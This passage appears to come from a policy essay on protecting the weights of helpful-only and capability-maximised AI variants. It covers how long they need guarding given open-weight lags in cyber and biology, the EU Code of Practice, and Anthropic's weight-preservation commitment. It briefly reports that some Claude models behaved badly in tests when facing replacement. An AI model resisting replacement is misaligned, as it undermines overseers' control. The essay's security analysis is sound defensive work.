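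But equal protection is a demanding standard for variants on research systems. In an earlier example, the released model ran at 20 sites, each with a 0.5% annual risk of theft, and three helpful-only copies were on research systems, each with a 2% annual risk. Suppose the developer could either halve the risk at all 20 sites or bring the three research copies up to the sites' existing standard.

| Improvement | Chance that someone steals either version | Chance that someone steals the helpful-only version |
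|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| Halve the risk at the 20 sites | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Bring the three research copies up to standard | 10.9% | 1.5% |

The two improvements are almost equally good against a state, which can use either version, but only the second helps against a thief who needs the helpful-only version. The second would probably also be cheaper, since it involves three copies and doesn't affect customers. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever a few badly guarded copies account for much of the risk.

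The second view is right about access. Somebody with a stolen login cannot retrain the model, so it matters a great deal whether the endpoint behind that login refuses harmful requests. Tighter limits are also easier to impose on a helpful-only endpoint than on a product with millions of users, because a few dozen testers can put up with short-lived logins and a second person's approval. The main danger is that a company might use security as an excuse to keep outsiders from testing its models properly, so limits should restrict how evaluators use a variant before they restrict whether evaluators get it at all.

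Capability-maximised and unfiltered variants need stronger protection on either view. They can do more than the released model, so a rule that sets security by capability should already require stronger security for them, as long as the developer assesses each version separately. A developer that assesses only the released model and applies the result to the other versions will give its most dangerous weights too little protection.

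The EU's Code comes closest to the second view, because Appendix 3.4 requires security measures suited to an evaluator's heightened access. Anthropic's recommendation about malicious insiders and less restricted internal tools is consistent with that view, but it is not a commitment. The two state laws leave the matter to the companies. None of these rules specifies how many people may use a helpful-only model, how soon their logins should expire, or whether its weights may be stored on an ordinary research cluster.

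## How long the variants need protection

A developer that tightly restricts a helpful-only model must also decide when it can lift the restrictions. The danger of a theft ends when an equally capable model becomes free to download, when defences improve enough that the model's dangerous skills no longer work, or when the developer deletes every copy.

Launching the ordinary version as a paid service does none of these things, so the weights of both the ordinary and helpful-only versions still need protection afterward. The weights stay secret, and the world's software still has the same flaws. There are probably more copies to steal, because the developer now runs the model wherever it serves customers. Those customers can use the model only with its safeguards on. The launch changes even less for the helpful-only version, which the developer never sells.

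A free equivalent removes the reason to steal a model, but it doesn't make the world safer, since anyone can then misuse the same abilities without stealing anything. The developer gained time by keeping its weights secret.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured this delay in days. For each major open-weight release, he counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Raschka's other examples range from 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 model to 175 days for Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on December 1.

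By December 3 the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because it was still the best open-weight model. A closed model only slightly better than Fable 5.1 would have no free equivalent until the next big open-weight release. The lag is therefore shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, and the average lag is a better guide for a developer planning its security.

Data for May 2026 from the research organisation Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind closed models since January. That gap equals 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models have been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks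 about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

The lag is longer for cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (October 2026) found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

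Safeguards can also distort the comparison. According to Mozilla, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 as customers received it, with an older model answering the queries that Fable's safeguards blocked. A thief with the weights would not be limited to the older model's answers on those queries, so an open-weight model that matched Fable's public score might still be weaker than the stolen model.

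### A worked example

The time until a free equivalent appears should be counted from when the developer finishes the helpful-only model, which can be well before the launch. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the non-profit got access to several configurations of OpenAI's model on October 26, including an unreleased "railfree" one without biological safeguards. OpenAI launched the ordinary version on November 17, so a version without refusals in at least one dangerous field existed 22 days or more before the launch. It isn't clear whether the railfree configuration has its own weights, because SecureBio describes all the configurations as sharing one underlying checkpoint.

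Let d be the time from the completion of the helpful-only model to the launch, L the open-weight lag after the launch, and u the time somebody needs to turn the open-weight model into a usable substitute. The developer then has to protect the helpful-only model for:

d + L + u

The last term accounts for the time needed to remove a substitute model's refusals and find somewhere to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and both from the time until an actual attack. The table uses one month for the last term, about how long it took for an edited GLM-5.3 to go on sale.

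| Estimate of the lag | L | Free equivalent without refusals | Months after October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release day (Raschka) | 64 days | February 20, 2027 | 3.8 |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | 4 months | April 17, 2027 | 5.7 |
| Cyberattack (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 months | June 17 to July 17, 2027 | 7.7–8.7 |
| General ability, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | August 17 to October 17, 2027 | 9.7–11.7 |

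On Epoch AI's average, the helpful-only model needs protection for 173 days, only 22 of which come before the launch. If a theft is equally likely on any of those days and its harm is proportional to the thief's remaining head start, thefts after the launch account for (151/173)², or 76%, of the expected harm, so a developer that relaxed its security on launch day would still be exposed to most of the risk.

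These dates assume that the lag stays about the same, but the evidence conflicts on whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, slightly shorter than its estimate for 2026. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up completely in about 11 months, though a trend fitted to so few models could easily break. A thief could also extend the head start by training the stolen model further. A developer would be safer testing each new open-weight release against its own helpful-only model than deciding in advance when protection should end.

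### Cyberattack

The lag can differ greatly between fields. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out in July 2026. But in joint British and American tests that month, it scored 32.2% overall on cyberattack, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

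How long the variants need protection also depends on the kind of attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before the UK institute tested Kimi K3 on the same basis, compares models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long chain of steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

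Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months counts back from October to when the top closed models scored about the same as October's best open-weight model (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public since August, so the lag at their release was about two months shorter. Open-weight developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose, as Moonshot did when it left security training out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

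AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before everyone else gets similar abilities without the safeguards. Theft shortens that time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that reached its level. Defenders therefore had about four months. If somebody had stolen a helpful-only Mythos Preview and published it in the first week, defenders would have had almost no time.

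People disagree about whether losing those months would have been a catastrophe. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert later argued that a leak would have sped up an existing trend in cyberattacks without changing its nature, since little had visibly gone wrong more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. By October 30, after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, Lambert still largely held that view but was nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

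A quiet month is weak evidence, because attackers need time to turn a new tool into a working operation. Lambert himself notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But he is probably right that patching reduces the value of a stolen hacking model, since the thief can no longer use the fixed flaws against up-to-date systems.

However, patching doesn't remove the model's ability to find the next flaw, and it can even help an attacker. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but not yet sent them to users. Many organisations are slower still to install fixes. One critic of openly releasing dangerous capabilities points out in The Next Web's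 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

### Biology

The lag in dangerous biology is harder to estimate. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and the public comparisons in biology are few and small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge about biological threats. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. These results would suggest a lag of only a few months.

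A small test from September 2026 gives a similar impression. For *Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im (2026) asked several models a harmless research question about a laboratory technique for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. A molecular biologist gave Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model 85% each and Claude Opus 5 75%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question with one grader can't establish that open-weight models have caught up, and the task was to summarise published research, which is much easier than rescuing a failed experiment.

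Frontier models' progress in biology has also been uneven. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a distinct step up from earlier models. The model scored about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than its predecessor on two other tests. Its railfree version scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, compared with 72.8% for the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra.

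To someone planning a biological attack, the older variant may therefore be just as useful as the new one. A developer that moved its best security to the new model and neglected the old one could leave an equally dangerous model exposed to theft. The period during which the biological capability needs protection also began with the older variant, so a free equivalent to GPT-6 Astra might remove most of the reason to steal either variant.

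Defences are less likely to end the danger in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but it takes much longer to develop, stockpile and distribute a vaccine. Checks on DNA orders are a useful defence, but SecureBio's test measures how well a model can help someone get around them.

The models have also become more reliable. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 experiment in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models, which often gave them incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a helpful-only model stolen now could be useful to a novice in a way that one stolen in mid-2025 was not. It would stay useful for years because the biology it describes does not change. Its theft would matter until a free model was as good.

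The variants therefore need protection until open-weight models have caught up in every one of the separate fields. If open-weight models matched GPT-6.2 Astra in general ability by April 2027 but in hacking only by July, the developer would have to keep guarding the helpful-only version until July, or later if they took longer to match it in biology.

### When the EU Code's duty ends

The *Code of Practice* requires companies to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". It also exempts them from its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Launching a paid service does not end these duties, and neither does an improvement in the world's defences.

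The exemption does not specify which capabilities count. Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, shows why this matters. On the index that Raschka used, Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. A company that went by general scores could have treated Fable 5 as exempt from November 4, less than five months after its launch. But the same weights also power Mythos 5, and a few weeks before that date, the best open-weight model at hacking had only matched closed models from March or April. Fable 5's weights may well still have been better at hacking than any downloadable model.

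An interpretation that requires the downloadable model to be superior in every capability that creates a serious risk would fit the clause's purpose better, but the wording would also allow an overall comparison. On either reading, equal capability is not enough, because the exempt model has to be inferior.

### Does publishing the refusing version free the helpful-only one?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of its ordinary, refusing model and keeps the helpful-only version private. The Code does not directly address this case, so any answer is an interpretation.

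The company could argue that its duty to protect the variants has ended, because the Code treats the versions of a model as one model for most purposes and the public can now download that model's parameters. The company could also argue that little is left to protect, since anyone can remove the refusals from the published parameters.

The opposite reading seems stronger. If "model" includes the helpful-only version, "its parameters" should include that version's parameters, which the company has not published. The duty exists to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable, and publishing one set of weights does not by itself make those risks acceptable for every other set. On this reading, the company must keep protecting the helpful-only version until it publishes or deletes that version, or until the exemption applies.

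The exemption would not clearly apply to a helpful-only variant of a company's own published model. The company might claim that the variant is inferior, because helpful-only models often score slightly lower than the originals on general tests. But a model that refuses can score zero on a dangerous task that its helpful-only version completes, so a fair comparison would test both without refusals. They would then probably score about the same.

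For an ordinary helpful-only model, the dispute matters little in practice, because altered copies of the published model would soon be free to download. The company could reasonably guard its own helpful-only version less heavily, whichever reading is correct.

The end date is ambiguous in another way, because the clause does not specify who must make the parameters available. If a thief posted the refusing version online, the company might argue that its duty had ended for every version. The leaked model might even count as a downloadable model under the exemption, and so release other companies from protecting weaker models. The drafters probably did not intend a theft to have that effect.

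### When the ordinary weights are already public

Nobody needs to steal gpt-oss, because OpenAI published its weights, and a plain helpful-only version would hardly be worth stealing either. But OpenAI did not publish the versions that Wallace and colleagues trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Capability-maximised variants like these may be the only weights that an open-weight developer still has to protect from theft.

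If publishing the ordinary model ended the duty for all its versions, the Code would not require such a developer to protect the only version anyone had a reason to steal. This is the best argument for treating each version's weights separately. The exemption would not help the developer either until another downloadable model overtook the variant, because a successfully maximised variant is, by design, more capable in its field than the published model.

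The danger could also end sooner if someone repeated the specialist training on the published weights. The timing depends on how hard it is to assemble the training data and on whether that person shares the result.

The gpt-oss variants have probably lost most of their value to a thief. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores about 152. That difference is larger than the average gap between open and closed models, and specialist training had added fairly little to gpt-oss. A maximised version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, if one existed, would need much more careful protection, because on December 3 no downloadable model was better.

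### Promises to keep old models

Some developers have reasons to keep weights long after the models are retired. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have interests. The company also noted that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

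Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* describes Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The Code of Practice requires companies to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but this requirement does not cover the weights.

A company can preserve a model without keeping it in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to others on request. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is not promising the same for every model, because the cost rises with each one it serves.

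Anthropic's promise does not mention helpful-only models. The company has never publicly released one, so the promise covers them only if they count as being in significant internal use. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 that conducted thousands of audits of its successor plausibly qualifies. A snapshot that evaluators used for one round of tests probably does not, so Anthropic could delete it without breaking the promise. The company has not published a definition that would settle which models qualify.

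For any model the promise does cover, Anthropic can't end the danger of theft by deleting the weights, so it has to protect them until free models overtake them. For older models, that may not take long. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored it on Epoch AI's general index, though the margin was well within the uncertainty of the scores, and by June GLM-5.2 had matched it on AISI's simulated networks. A thief who wanted the helpful-only Opus 4.5 for hacking could now do about as well with a free download. There is too little evidence to tell whether the same is true for biology.
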